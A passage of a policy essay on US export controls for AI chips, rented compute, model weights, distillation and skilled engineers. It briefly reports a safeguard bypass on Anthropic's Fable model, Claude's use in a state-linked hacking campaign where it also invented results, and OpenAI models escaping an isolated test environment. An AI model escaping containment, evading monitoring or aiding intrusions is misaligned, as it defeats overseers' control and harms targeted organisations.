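None of these rules stopped Chinese developers from renting chips. A Singaporean company could legally buy thousands of Nvidia chips and let a developer in Beijing use them over a network. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) called cloud access a path of least resistance around the controls. *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that by August BIS was mapping how Chinese firms rented Nvidia chips abroad. The Chinese company Moonshot had drawn attention to the practice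 with its Kimi K3 model.

### The rule of 19 November 2026

The current rule is BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect on 19 November. The Treasury and the National Security Council, rather than BIS, wrote it, according to BIS's announcement (2026). The text uses "Super Intelligence" wherever earlier rules used "artificial intelligence", following an executive order.

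The rule controls compute rental by controlling the chips. Anyone who ships advanced chips to a data centre needs a licence if they know the data centre will provide a "significant" amount of compute to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. The location of the data centre doesn't matter, although *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) describes the rule as covering data centres in the embargoed countries. If a data centre takes on such customers after the chips arrive, its owner or operator must get a licence then.

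The law firm Morrison Foerster's guide, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), gives the threshold for "significant" as 12,000,000 TPP. The H100 performs about 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is 989 × 16, or about 15,800. The threshold is therefore equivalent to about 760 H100s, or about 190 chips four times as powerful, roughly the level of Nvidia's best in 2025.

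That is a small data centre by 2026 standards, but it isn't negligible. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported that the final training run of its V3 model in 2024 used about 2.8 million chip-hours on H800s, which have the same TPP as the H100. That run took two months on 2,048 chips and would take about five months on 760.

Data centres that work together as one system count as one for the threshold. A Chinese company could apparently still rent 700 chips from each of ten unconnected data centres. This would be a poor way to train one large model, because the chips in a training run constantly exchange results. It would work well for serving users or running ten separate experiments. Anthropic argues for controls partly because such experiments are valuable.

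The rule also exempts "commercial recommender systems", which choose products for online shops or posts for social media users. The chips that run these systems can be switched to training a language model, so the exemption depends on someone checking how the chips are used.

BIS will judge applications case by case, without a presumption of denial. Data centres that already served Chinese customers above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence or face "future export restrictions". Morrison Foerster says BIS's claims about the legal status of those earlier arrangements are contestable. The threat may work even if a court would side with the data centres, because a data centre that can't buy next year's chips will soon lose its customers.

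The rule requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS thinks they are likely to be diverted. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt if the exporters file reports. BIS says countries that tolerate evasion may face import restrictions or a lower standing in the export control system.

The rule removes some of the ways foundries can show that a chip isn't a restricted AI chip when its designer is from a place that needs a licence to buy AI chips. This is meant to stop a Chinese designer from ordering advanced chips through a factory in a third country. The rule also formally abolishes most of the 2025 worldwide licensing system, including its control on model weights.

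The Institute for Security and Technology noted that restricting remote access shifts the job from blocking shipments to managing how companies use compute over time. BIS could once make a single check on where a chip went, but now it also has to track who uses the chip, and for what, for as long as the chip runs.

### Smuggled and rented chips

Smuggling seems to have grown as the controls tightened. A late-2023 analysis by the think tank CNAS suggested that the volume was still fairly low but would grow, according to the research group Epoch AI. For 2024, CNAS's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025) cites reports from six news outlets that add up to tens to hundreds of thousands of smuggled chips.

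One smuggler in the CNAS paper reportedly handled servers containing 2,400 H100s for $120 million, or $50,000 per chip. If the same servers would have cost about $35,000 per chip legally, the buyer paid about 40 percent extra. Insurers charged a similar percentage to smuggle bulky textile machines out of Britain in 1841, and continental mills still bought them.

Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) give the highest estimate in *No Red Flags*, an article by the chip analysts SemiAnalysis. They say their data show that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips ended up in China. That is about 1.1 million chips if an H100 uses about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling. The estimate is a running total rather than a figure for one year, so it needn't contradict the CNAS range. However, it rests on a private company's data and is hard for others to check.

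C4ADS (September 2026), a research organisation that investigates illicit trade, mapped how Chinese universities acquired restricted chips that middlemen shipped through Southeast Asia. One importer with a complicated ownership structure brought in $4.6 billion worth of chips while already under US scrutiny.

The Megaspeed case shows that officials can know about a problem and still not act. Washington was investigating Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company, for supplying American compute to Chinese customers. Johnson mentions reports that the company made $12 billion in chip deals with Nvidia. At $25,000 to $35,000 a chip, that would buy roughly 340,000 to 480,000 chips. Some may have gone to China, but until November Chinese customers could often legally rent chips that stayed outside the country.

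Rhodium Group cites reports that the Commerce Department paused its Megaspeed investigation after Nvidia's general counsel contacted BIS, and that it delayed putting Megaspeed on the Entity List for months. BIS listed Megaspeed and six related companies on 23 November, after Huang had resigned from Nvidia over disclosures about his relationship with a Megaspeed executive. He was running Nvidia again by 4 December. *US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance chips* (Shilov, 2026) identifies a possible gap in the listing for weaker chips.

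The leaks are small compared with Nvidia's output but very large compared with China's. IFP (2026) estimated in March that one million H200s would give Chinese laboratories about four times as much compute as all the chips China could make that year, which implies that China's output would equal about 250,000 H200s. The H200 has the same TPP as the H100, so SemiAnalysis's 1.1 million smuggled chips would equal more than four years of Chinese production at the 2026 rate. The smuggled chips would still number less than a quarter of the AI chips Nvidia made in 2025 alone, most of which were more powerful.

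If these figures are roughly right, the most valuable change would be to enforce the existing controls. But the benefit would be temporary, because smuggled chips wear out or become obsolete and China is building factories.

### What Chinese factories can make

Estimates of Huawei's output vary about tenfold. The Commerce Department said Huawei could make only 200,000 AI chips in 2025. Bloomberg reported plans to double output to 600,000 in 2026, which implies about 300,000 in 2025. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* forecast millions in 2025, followed by a shortage of HBM. Some of the difference may come from the TSMC dies, which let Huawei assemble far more chips than it could have with Chinese-made dies alone.

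Huawei is far behind Nvidia even by the highest estimate of its output. McGuire judged each Nvidia chip made in 2025 to be five or six times better than Huawei's, so Nvidia's five million chips were equivalent to at least 25 million of Huawei's. That is more than 12 times Huawei's output if it made two million chips, and more than 80 times if it made 300,000. But Nvidia sells all over the world, and China has to match only the chips its rivals use.

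By McGuire's reading of Huawei's published plans, the company would have no chip better than the 910C until the end of 2027, and Nvidia's best chip that year would have 26 times the performance of Huawei's. He thinks this is because the factories of SMIC, China's largest chipmaker, are probably stuck at the 7-nanometre generation of technology, so Huawei can't keep fitting more transistors into each chip.

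McGuire calculated that Huawei would need about 200 million chips in 2027 to equal Nvidia's output. He assumed that 30 percent of the dies work, that 75 percent of those survive packaging, and that half of the factories' advanced capacity goes to AI chips. On those assumptions, about 11 percent of the dies that the factories start would become AI chips, and Huawei would need that year 11 million silicon wafers, the discs from which chips are cut.

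SMIC reported a capacity of about 1.12 million wafers a month at the end of September 2026 (Tao 2026, *US signals tighter chip curbs as China advances domestic alternatives*, Global Times). The figure is in eight-inch wafers. Modern twelve-inch wafers have 2.25 times the area, so SMIC's capacity is equivalent to about six million of them a year. This total covers every kind of chip SMIC makes, mostly old designs. Matching Nvidia in 2027 would take nearly twice SMIC's entire capacity, all of it upgraded to its best process.

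McGuire helped run the controls, so he has a reason to think they work, and he based his forecast on plans Huawei published in 2025. But Chinese commentators agree with him on the main obstacle. Xiang Ligang told the Global Times in November 2026 that the most advanced lithography machines were still a bottleneck. SMIC's capacity grew by about 10 percent in a year, mostly in chips that don't need those machines.

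Substitution is going faster elsewhere in the supply chain. CSIS's *China's Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls* reports that Chinese companies are using more domestic AI chips, that local toolmakers are gaining market share, and that the controls have made China's localization effort more urgent and better coordinated. CEPA cites a study which found that controls between 2007 and 2019 led Chinese technology firms to produce more high-quality innovations. Those controls covered many other goods, so they are only indirect evidence about chips.

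This record gives some support to the critics' idea that controls make the rival's industry grow faster. It also suggests that the boost will be limited as long as China can't make EUV machines or enough HBM. A ban on Nvidia's chips can bring Chinese firms money and customers, but these won't help them quickly build a machine that only one company in the world knows how to make.

### Getting more from fewer chips

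A rival short of chips can also find ways to use less compute. DeepSeek is the usual example. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri 2025), a law article, reports that DeepSeek trained a model comparable to OpenAI's best for about $6 million, while American competitors spent roughly $100 million. The article adds that the full cost of developing DeepSeek's model was probably much higher.

Most of that saving came from progress that benefited everyone. Abiri also reports that the cost of training a model as good as GPT-3 fell about 70 percent a year, from $4.6 million in 2020 to $450,000 in 2022. At that rate, a $100 million model would cost $6 million after about 2.3 years. People usually quote $100 million for OpenAI's GPT-4, which finished training in 2022, and DeepSeek trained V3 in late 2024. DeepSeek's engineers were very good, but their saving was roughly in line with the trend.

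DeepSeek also used American chips, Nvidia's H800s, which Nvidia had sold openly until BIS closed the gap in its 2022 rule. The model is therefore better evidence that the rule was badly drafted than that China could do without Nvidia. CNAS found that only two of the Chinese models it counted up to 2025 had been trained on Chinese chips.

Chinese chips have since become more useful for inference, or running a finished model. Developers can run DeepSeek's open-weight V4-Pro model on several configurations of Huawei's Ascend chips. One Chinese analyst in Tao's article says that Ascend and Cambricon chips can already handle many inference tasks. Training is harder to move to Chinese chips because it needs thousands of chips that work together reliably for weeks. Xiang expected the gap between the top American and Chinese models to last for some time, partly because large training clusters cost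 so much.

A leader with ten times as many chips can use the same efficiency gains as its rival and keep its lead at the frontier. But those gains also let the rival reach any fixed level of capability with fewer and fewer chips. Efficiency gains therefore do little to weaken the case for chip controls as a way to stop China from being first to a new capability, but they mean that controls can only delay China in getting a model that can find security holes.

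### A study of thirty chip companies

Critics say that controls also harm the supplier's own industry. People who disagree often cite CSIS's *Did U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Harm Innovation?*, a study of thirty American and allied semiconductor companies. Abiri cites it in a discussion of how Chinese firms adapted to the controls, as a sign that controls strengthened the companies they affected. But the study is not evidence about Chinese firms, because it doesn't cover any.

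For the study, Andreas Schumacher took the thirty companies in the Philadelphia Semiconductor Index as of September 2024. He used their calls with investors to sort them into those affected by the 2019 restrictions on Huawei, those affected by the October 2022 controls, and those unaffected. He then compared the two years before each measure with the two years after.

| Controls | Rise in research spending, affected firms | Rise in research spending, unaffected firms |
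|---|---|---|
| 2019 | About 30 percent | About 30 percent |
| 2022 | 68 percent | 27 percent |

Patent filings after 2019 rose by 21 percent at affected companies and 12 percent at the others. Filings after 2022 were not yet public.

The 2022 controls hit the companies that sold advanced chips and equipment for AI data centres, and demand for those products boomed soon afterwards. Schumacher notes this, along with government subsidies and the firms' strong market positions. The sample may also understate the harm, since a company that the controls had badly damaged might have dropped out of the index by 2024. His data show that the controls hadn't visibly reduced research spending after two years, but not how much the companies would have spent without them.

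The evidence against the controls also has problems. CEPA reports a New York Federal Reserve analysis that found the new controls cost American companies $130 billion in market value and reduced their lending, profits and employment. Schumacher describes the same research as covering all industries since 1997, which makes it a weaker guide to AI chips. ITIF's *Decoupling Risks* (2025) estimates that a complete loss of the Chinese market would cost $77 billion in sales, about 12 percent of the world's chip sales in 2024.

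Such a loss matters less while customers elsewhere will buy every advanced chip the foundries can make. If Nvidia can sell a chip in Texas instead of Shanghai, a ban costs it little. The losses ITIF describes would matter much more if the AI boom ended and Chinese customers had meanwhile switched to Huawei.

### How much time the controls buy

Estimates of the American lead in compute depend on what they count. IFP calculated that the United States would gain 31 times as much AI compute as China in 2026 if Washington banned all AI chip exports to China and stopped smuggling completely. That multiple would fall below 4 if Nvidia could sell China the B30A, a cut-down version of its newer chips. Rhodium Group instead compares all the compute installed in the United States with all that Chinese firms can use, including what they rent and smuggle, and starts from a sixfold gap.

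By 2027 the gap already differs between its two scenarios, managed access (bargaining with Beijing and renting through American cloud companies) and strict enforcement. If the compute needed for a given result falls by a constant factor f every year, and each side's best training run grows in proportion to its total compute, then a compute gap of G puts the rival roughly ln(G) / ln(f) years behind. The extra delay from strict enforcement is the difference between the two scenarios' delays. The last two rows of the table give it for two values of f. The first, 3.3, matches Abiri's figure of a 70 percent fall each year.

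| | 2027 | 2030, weak Chinese production | 2030, strong Chinese production |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gap with managed access | 7 times | 5 times | 3 times |
| Gap with strict enforcement | 12 times | 17 times | 5 times |
| Extra delay if f = 3.3 | 5 months | 12 months | 5 months |
| Extra delay if f = 6 | 4 months | 8 months | 3 months |

The estimated delays are probably too long. Abiri reports that the United States had about ten times as much AI compute as China. By the same formula, Chinese models should have been almost two years behind. But the top American model's lead on a public leaderboard shrank from 9.3 percent to 1.7 percent between January 2024 and February 2025, and other estimates put the gap at months. Chinese developers could learn from published research and distil American models, and American companies spent much of their compute serving customers. The estimated delays could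 be too short if AI starts to do most AI research and the leader's advantage compounds.

The figures for 2027 give the strongest support for denial. Strict enforcement would widen the gap from 6 times to 12 times within about a year, well inside the three to five years that Amodei thinks matter most. A delay of four or five months is also comparable to those that make his plan for a slowdown possible. But Washington would have to prevent smuggling and unlicensed renting, which it has failed to do since 2022. Tao reports that CNBC expects tighter chip access and limits on distillation to widen the gap between the models through 2027.

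Critics of broad controls can point to the last column, where China expands production successfully. After four years of strict enforcement, the American advantage there would be 5 times, smaller than at the start. That is a good reason not to expect chip controls to work for decades, but it's a weaker argument against having them now, because with managed access the advantage in that column would be only 3 times.

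For advocates of controlled sales, managed access looks better than Huang's original policy, since renting gives Washington faster leverage than selling. The American advantage would still rise slightly, to 7 times in 2027, because managed access also closes the unregulated routes, but it would be smaller than under strict enforcement. The November rule allows either policy, since BIS can approve or refuse each licence.

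Rhodium Group thinks a muddled mix of the two policies is most likely, because Washington fears Chinese retaliation and its officials disagree. It also finds that either policy requires an end to chip smuggling and unregulated chip renting. Smuggled chips earn money for middlemen and some for Nvidia, but they give Washington no leverage, so even supporters of sales have reason to want better enforcement.

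The largest difference in the table, between 17 times and 5, comes from Chinese factories. Restrictions on Nvidia's chips can do little to prevent the lower figure and may make it more likely. Controls on HBM and lithography machines could prevent it if the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea also keep them in place.

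## Model weights: controlling a product that can be copied whole

Controls on chips and chipmaking machines are much less useful if a rival can take the finished model. Training a leading model takes thousands of chips and months of computing, while copying its weights takes hours.

### What a thief gets

*Sovereign by necessity* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) reports that Kimi K3, which Moonshot introduced in July 2026, consists of 2.8 trillion learned numbers. At one byte each, they would make a 2.8-terabyte file, which would fit on an ordinary hard drive and take a little over six hours to send over a one-gigabit connection.

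Running one copy of a model that size takes the memory of about 20 of Nvidia's H200 chips, worth roughly $600,000. If one copy can handle 50 people at a time, serving a million simultaneous users would need 400,000 chips, which is more than China's output for 2026, estimated by IFP at the equivalent of about 250,000 H200s. Chip controls would therefore do a lot to stop a thief from offering a stolen model to a whole economy, but little to stop the thief from using it to look for security holes. Even the November 2026 rule on rented chips would let a Chinese company run about 38 copies in a foreign data centre without a licence.

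Weights break the historical pattern at the start. Unlike a stolen drawing or a shipment of machines, a stolen model works the same day.

After that, stolen weights are more like the Soviet machines that went to Chinese steelworks without Soviet experts to teach the workers. The thief doesn't get the mix of training data, the code that kept the training run from failing, or the record of experiments that didn't work, and nobody can work these out from the weights.

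In the earlier example of a rival held to 80 percent of its pace, the leader needed 30 months to build a 6-month lead. One theft would immediately erase the lead in the models each side can use, but most of the lead in making new ones would remain. The rival's own next model would still be about 6 months late, unless the stolen one helped to build it.

A stolen model can help its new owner somewhat, because the owner can keep training it. In early 2023 Meta gave approved researchers access to its LLaMA models, and within about a week someone had posted the weights online. That March, Stanford researchers with legitimate access spent less than $600 to train the smallest LLaMA model on 52,000 examples written by an OpenAI model, which made it much better at following instructions. This kind of further training costs much less than training a model from scratch, and it doesn't require knowing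 how the original was trained.

### The control Commerce never enforced

The Biden administration put model weights under export control in January 2025, in its last days. A new entry on the control list, ECCN 4E091, covered the weights of closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations, according to the law firm Perkins Coie. Developers of closed models keep the weights private. An H100 chip performs at most about 10^15 operations a second, so 20,000 of them running at half that speed would take about four months to perform 10^26 operations.

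The rule, as recorded in AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), also covered weights trained abroad if the data centre used controlled American chips. In effect, BIS treated the data centre as a factory and the model as its product. Companies from 18 close allies could receive weights without a licence, but only if they stored them in a facility that met certain BIS security guidelines. BIS also warned cloud companies that a foreign customer who trained such a model on their machines might send the weights to a forbidden destination.

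Companies were due to comply from 15 May 2025, but on 13 May the Trump administration announced that it wouldn't enforce the rule. GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026) found that the rule was still legally in effect a year later, because Commerce had not taken the steps needed to repeal it. Woodward and Rogoyski, like many others, write that the administration rescinded it in May 2025. BIS removed the entry on 19 November 2026, as Morrison Foerster reports. The control on weights was therefore in law for 22 months, and officials never applied it.

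A licence requirement for closed weights would have added little protection. A developer that earns its money from a closed model already has a commercial reason not to send the file to a competitor, and the requirement would not have stopped thieves, who don't apply for licences. The storage condition was probably the most useful part, since it would have made some foreign recipients guard the file, but it was dropped with the rest.

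### Why counting operations stopped working

The 10^26 threshold has also become less useful. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, disclosed on 4 December that the company had trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10^26 operations. According to a LessWrong post, *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), that figure covers the later stages of training as well as the first. A commenter there pointed out that "most" allows for Anthropic's strongest models to have used more. The old control might therefore have covered those models but missed nearly everything else the company sold.

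Better methods explain much of this. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) estimates that the compute needed for a given level of capability falls about sixfold a year. At that rate, a model that took 10^26 operations to train in January 2025 would take about 3 × 10^24 by December 2026. At the slower rate of 3.3-fold a year in the figures Abiri cites, it would take about 10^25.

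Anthropic had supported 10^26 FLOPs as a starting threshold in SB 53, California's law on large AI developers. Since June 2026 it has recommended 10^25, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish expects the lower threshold to affect his company more than most, because he thinks it trains more efficiently than its competitors. The proposal concerns domestic regulation, but an export control with the same threshold would also become outdated as training gets more efficient. Cutting the threshold by a factor of ten makes up for about 15 to 23 months of progress, depending on the rate, so officials would have to keep cutting it, and each cut would cover more small developers.

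A single number also doesn't distinguish between stages of training. The early stage, pretraining, once accounted for 90 to 99 percent of the compute, according to Epoch AI, but developers now get large gains from later stages that the rules often don't count. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that, in Kaplan's own data, Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet were nearly identical after pretraining but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's internal capability index.

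Kaplan would rather test what finished models can do, including how well they evade monitoring and how much they contribute to building their successors. Such tests measure the danger more directly than a count of training operations does. But a developer knows before training how many operations it plans to use, whereas it can test a model only once the model exists and can be stolen. Officials could still use a low compute threshold to decide which models to test.

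### Three weeks without Fable

Most customers never receive a model's weights. They send questions over the internet, and the developer's computers send back answers. In June 2026 the US government tried to use export law to control that service.

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both were the same underlying model, but Fable had strong safeguards for general use, and only a few trusted partners could use Mythos. Amazon researchers then found a way around Fable's safeguards that got it to identify software vulnerabilities. On 12 June the Commerce Department sent Anthropic an "is-informed" letter, which lets officials require a licence from one company without publishing a rule. The letter required a licence before any foreign person anywhere, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, could use either model, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department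 Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026).

Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone that night. According to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*, a second letter on 26 June exempted listed organisations, their foreign staff and Anthropic's foreign staff from the licence requirement for Mythos. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable returned the next day with a new filter.

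The interruption may not have improved security much. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that every model it tested, including its own small Haiku 4.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, could produce the one working demonstration of an attack that had alarmed officials. Anthropic is describing its own product, but the claim is specific enough for others to check. If it's right, foreigners lost access to a capability they could still get from a Chinese model.

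The episode did show that a government can cut off a hosted model within hours, which it can't do with a file or a factory that has already been exported. It can't take back answers users already have, but it can stop them from getting more. Soviet engineers kept what Ford taught them, whereas a company that has built its work around a rented model has to stop that work when it loses access.

It also showed that nationality is a poor test. The deemed export rule, which covers foreigners inside the country, works for a laboratory that knows its visitors by name but not for a website with millions of customers. The November rule on rented chips instead depends on where a company has its headquarters, which a cloud provider can find out much more easily. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, concluded that the order covered all foreigners probably because export law was the only tool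 available, not because anyone wanted to cut off Europe.

Even export controls may not fit, because they have not traditionally applied when foreigners use American software over the internet, according to the legal site Lawfare. In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act to extend them to cover such use. The government didn't publish the June order, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*. The head of BIS, Jeffrey Kessler, told a House committee that other agencies had not reviewed the order and didn't need to, according to S&P Global (2026).

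The French president warned that European governments couldn't build on models that might become unavailable overnight. Woodward and Rogoyski compare this with satellite navigation, where the mere possibility that Washington would deny access to GPS in a crisis led Europe to pay for its own system, Galileo. Washington therefore faces the same difficulty with rented models as with chip sales to China, because each time it cuts off access, it gives customers a reason to find a supplier that can't cut them off.

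### Guarding the file

*AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), which draws on more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and civil society, gives top priority to a national strategy to deter other states from stealing or sabotaging AI systems. Some of its authors work for Irregular, a company that sells security testing to AI developers, and the paper discloses that its recommendations could bring the company business. But the ranking is plausible, since no private company can easily hold off a foreign intelligence service alone.

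Two of the top ten priorities concern the weights. A developer can encrypt them on disk, but the chips have to decrypt them to run the model, and an intruder with enough access could then copy them from memory. Confidential computing reduces this risk by decrypting the weights only inside a protected part of the processor. The experts also want a tamper-proof hardware module designed to hold the weights and resist attempts to extract them.

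A cruder defence relies on the size of the weights file, which is 2.8 terabytes, while a 1,000-word answer takes up about 6 kilobytes. If the developer limits the data leaving the machines that hold the weights to 10 megabits a second, those machines can still send about 200 answers a second. A thief using the whole connection would need 26 days to copy the file, which would give the developer time to notice. The developer would still have to stop people from carrying out drives. The limit also would not protect the training code, which is far smaller and would teach the thief more about how to build the next model.

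Security also slows researchers, who work with fewer permissions and more checks. If it slows a developer by 5 percent for two years, the developer loses 1.2 months. If a theft would wipe out a 6-month lead, the precautions are worth the delay when they cut the chance of theft by more than 20 percentage points. A company may see this differently from its government, because the company bears all the harm from the delay but only part of the harm from a theft. That is a good argument for funding security publicly or requiring it by law.

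AI is making theft easier. Woodward and Rogoyski describe a campaign that Anthropic detected in September 2025, in which a group it linked to the Chinese state used Claude to attack about 30 organisations. Claude did 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work, and a few of the intrusions succeeded. In July 2026, OpenAI models under test escaped an environment that the company believed was isolated and reached the systems of another company, Hugging Face. Developers should therefore not be too confident that such environments will keep thieves out.

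### Learning from the answers

A rival that can't steal a model can still distil it by training its own model on the answers. In an experiment DeepSeek published in January 2025, distillation worked much better than reinforcement learning, in which a model practises and gets rewards for correct solutions. The company used each method on a mid-sized model from Alibaba and tested the results on a difficult American school mathematics contest. The version trained with reinforcement learning scored 47 percent. The version trained on worked solutions written by DeepSeek's stronger R1 model scored 73 percent, and R1 itself scored 80 percent.

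DeepSeek was distilling its own model, with full access to its reasoning. The most specific evidence about distilling another company's model comes from Anthropic, which said in February 2026 that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, another Chinese company, had collected more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. If each answer was about 750 words long, the answers would have cost about $240,000 at $15 per million tokens, the word fragments that AI companies charge for, which is a tiny fraction of the cost of training a leading model.

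Those numbers show that the companies tried hard to distil Claude, but not how much this improved their models. The numbers also come from a competitor of all three companies. Distillation could explain much of the narrowing of the American lead, but so could good Chinese research.

Distillation resembles reverse engineering. The owner sells the model's answers, though not for this use, and the copier learns what a good product does without learning how the owner made it. The copier also has to wait for the original, as the Soviet chipmakers at Zelenograd did, but the delay is much shorter because nobody has to build a factory. A distilled model can be strong after a training run well below any compute threshold.

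Developers can hide their models' detailed reasoning and show only a summary, as OpenAI began to do in 2024. This withholds some of the best training material, although rivals can still learn a good deal from the finished answers. Developers can also look for many accounts that send similar questions, but 16 million exchanges across 24,000 accounts over three months is only about seven a day per account, which looks like ordinary use. Strict identity checks would help more, and would also have let Anthropic obey the June order without cutting off its American users.

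Keeping the best models private would stop distillation, but the developer would lose the revenue that pays for its research. A more practical option is to use each new model internally for, say, three months before selling it, so that distillers start three months later. The delay costs the developer some sales, and it works only while no competitor releases an equally good model.

### Weights anyone can download

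Distillation and theft matter less for a model whose developer gives the weights away. Meta pioneered such open-weight releases, and Chinese companies now lead them. When Moonshot introduced Kimi K3, the UK's AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, CAISI, tested how well it could attack computer systems:

| Test | Kimi K3 | Leading closed models |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks, out of 41, in which the model could run any code it liked on the target | 0 | about 20 |
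| Average step reached in a 32-step simulated break-in at a company | 17 | 28.5 |
| Complete break-ins in ten attempts | 1 | 6 or 7 |

A human expert would need about 20 hours for that break-in. The testers switched off the closed models' outside safeguards to measure their full ability, so ordinary customers would have got less from them. K3's own safeguards didn't stop it from attempting the attacks. With open weights, users can also remove safeguards by further training, and the developer can't install a new filter the way Anthropic did in June.

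The closed models were clearly better, so withholding them still denied attackers some capability. But K3 finished the break-in once, and an attacker can try many times. If one attempt in ten succeeds, ten attempts give a 65 percent chance of at least one success. Retrying helps less on the hardest tasks, where K3 failed every time.

The 2025 control on model weights didn't cover open models, so a developer could have escaped it by publishing its model. Controlling a file that anyone can download would have been pointless, but the exemption meant that the control covered only models whose owners were already keeping them private. The US government also can't order a Chinese company to keep a model private. It can only slow the development of the company's next model by restricting chips.

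Woodward and Rogoyski compare open weights to encryption software, which the United States tried to keep from spreading in the 1990s until academic papers and free software defeated the controls. Graylin and Rosenwasser likewise argue that export controls can't stop frontier AI from spreading. The comparison is a good one for open weights, but it works much less well for closed weights. A competent programmer could write an encryption program from a published description, but nobody can write out a model's trillions of numbers from a paper about it. A closed model stays scarce until someone steals it, distils it or spends the money to train one as good.

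Woodward and Rogoyski warn that Beijing could also restrict Chinese companies' future releases, for instance after someone used a Chinese model against Chinese interests. Countries that treat Chinese open models as insurance against Washington would keep the versions they had downloaded, but those would become outdated.

### A model as a teacher

A customer can also ask a model how to make things. Anyone with an internet connection can now go through the repeated questions and answers that the Defense Science Board saw in successful technical assistance. The model can answer in Chinese, Finnish and Russian, so users don't have to wait for interpreters, as the Soviet experts in China did.

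Models learn mostly from text, so they can teach much of a field's codified knowledge but little of what its workers never recorded. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre found in March 2026 that models' performance at hacking fell sharply in areas with little training data, such as reverse engineering. A model can probably explain the published physics of an EUV lithography machine very well, but it won't have learned the adjustments that ASML's engineers make by habit. Models also give wrong answers confidently. In the 2025 espionage campaign, Claude invented some of its results, and the attackers had to check them by hand.

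Even partial teaching could matter a lot. In the earlier example, a recipient lacked 40 production steps, each of which took three months to work out alone or one month with a teacher. Suppose a model can teach 30 of them as well as a human expert could. The recipient then needs 60 months instead of 120 without foreign engineers, and a ban on those engineers delays it by 20 months instead of 80. The figure of 30 is invented, and the real share surely varies by industry. It should be highest where the work consists of text and code and lowest where it depends on touch, smell or a particular machine.

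Existing law may already cover some of this, since Lawfare notes that the export rules' definition of technology arguably includes a model's answers. Enforcing that would mean filtering the answers. Suppose one question in 100,000 seeks controlled production know-how, and a filter catches 99 percent of these but wrongly blocks 1 percent of all others. It would block about 1,000 innocent questions, many of them from engineering students, for each one it was meant to stop. Anthropic accepted that kind of tradeoff for hacking with its new Fable filter, but officials would find it harder to justify for chemistry or metalworking, where a patient reader could find most of the same answers in a library.

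A model can pass on more know-how in AI research than in any other field, because so much of the work is reading papers, writing code and running experiments on a computer. So someone who steals the weights of a strong model also gets a research assistant that can work on the next model without the original developer's help. The thief is therefore held back less by missing the training recipes than a steelworks was by missing trainers. How much less depends on how far the assistant can replace the researchers who built it, and on whether the thief has enough chips to rerun their experiments.

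## Skilled people: hiring, training and limits on movement

A rival that lacks the people who built a chip machine or an AI model can try to hire them. Governments have good reason to worry, because an engineer may carry know-how that no document contains. But they should also hesitate to close their borders to foreign experts, because most of those who could take know-how away add to it while they work there. The Cold War provides an example to support each concern.

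### Two engineers who went to Leningrad

Joel Barr and Alfred Sarant were American electrical engineers who spied for the Soviet Union in the 1940s as part of Julius Rosenberg's ring. According to Usdin's *Tracking Julius Rosenberg's Lesser Known Associates* (2005), they copied more than 9,000 secret pages on over 100 weapons programmes. Their jobs were fairly junior, but they helped plan radar production, so they had to know how all the parts fitted together. A former supervisor recalled that Barr could walk into any section of the plant.

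A check with his previous employer would have stopped Barr early. The US Army's Signal Corps fired him as a communist in February 1942. Less than a month later he was working on highly classified radar at Western Electric, one of the Corps' main suppliers, because the company never asked the Corps why he had left.

Both men fled in 1950 as the FBI closed in on the ring, Sarant from New York State and Barr from Paris. In Prague they led 30 engineers who built a computer for aiming anti-aircraft guns. They moved to Leningrad in 1956. In May 1962 Sarant, now called Filipp Staros, persuaded the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, to create a centre for microelectronics at Zelenograd. Sarant became the centre's second in command, in charge of institutes with more than 20,000 researchers.

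The two men can't have brought recipes for making chips, because both had left the United States by 1950, eight years before anyone built an integrated circuit. The physicist Mark Kuchment, who interviewed Sarant's former staff for *The American connection to Soviet microelectronics*, thinks Sarant's main assets were his wartime experience at Bell Labs, which had taught him how to run a research organisation, and his habit of reading dozens of American journals. Staff had to read the American literature on their topic before they could see him. Control lists don't describe such general tacit knowledge.

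Accounts differ on how much the Soviet Union gained. Kuchment writes that none of Sarant's computers was in mass production when he died in 1979. Usdin, who interviewed Barr, calls one of them a mainstay of civilian industry and says another was still aiming torpedoes for half a dozen navies in 2005. Both can be right about the torpedo computer, since a navy needs only one for each submarine, but they seem to conflict about the industrial one.

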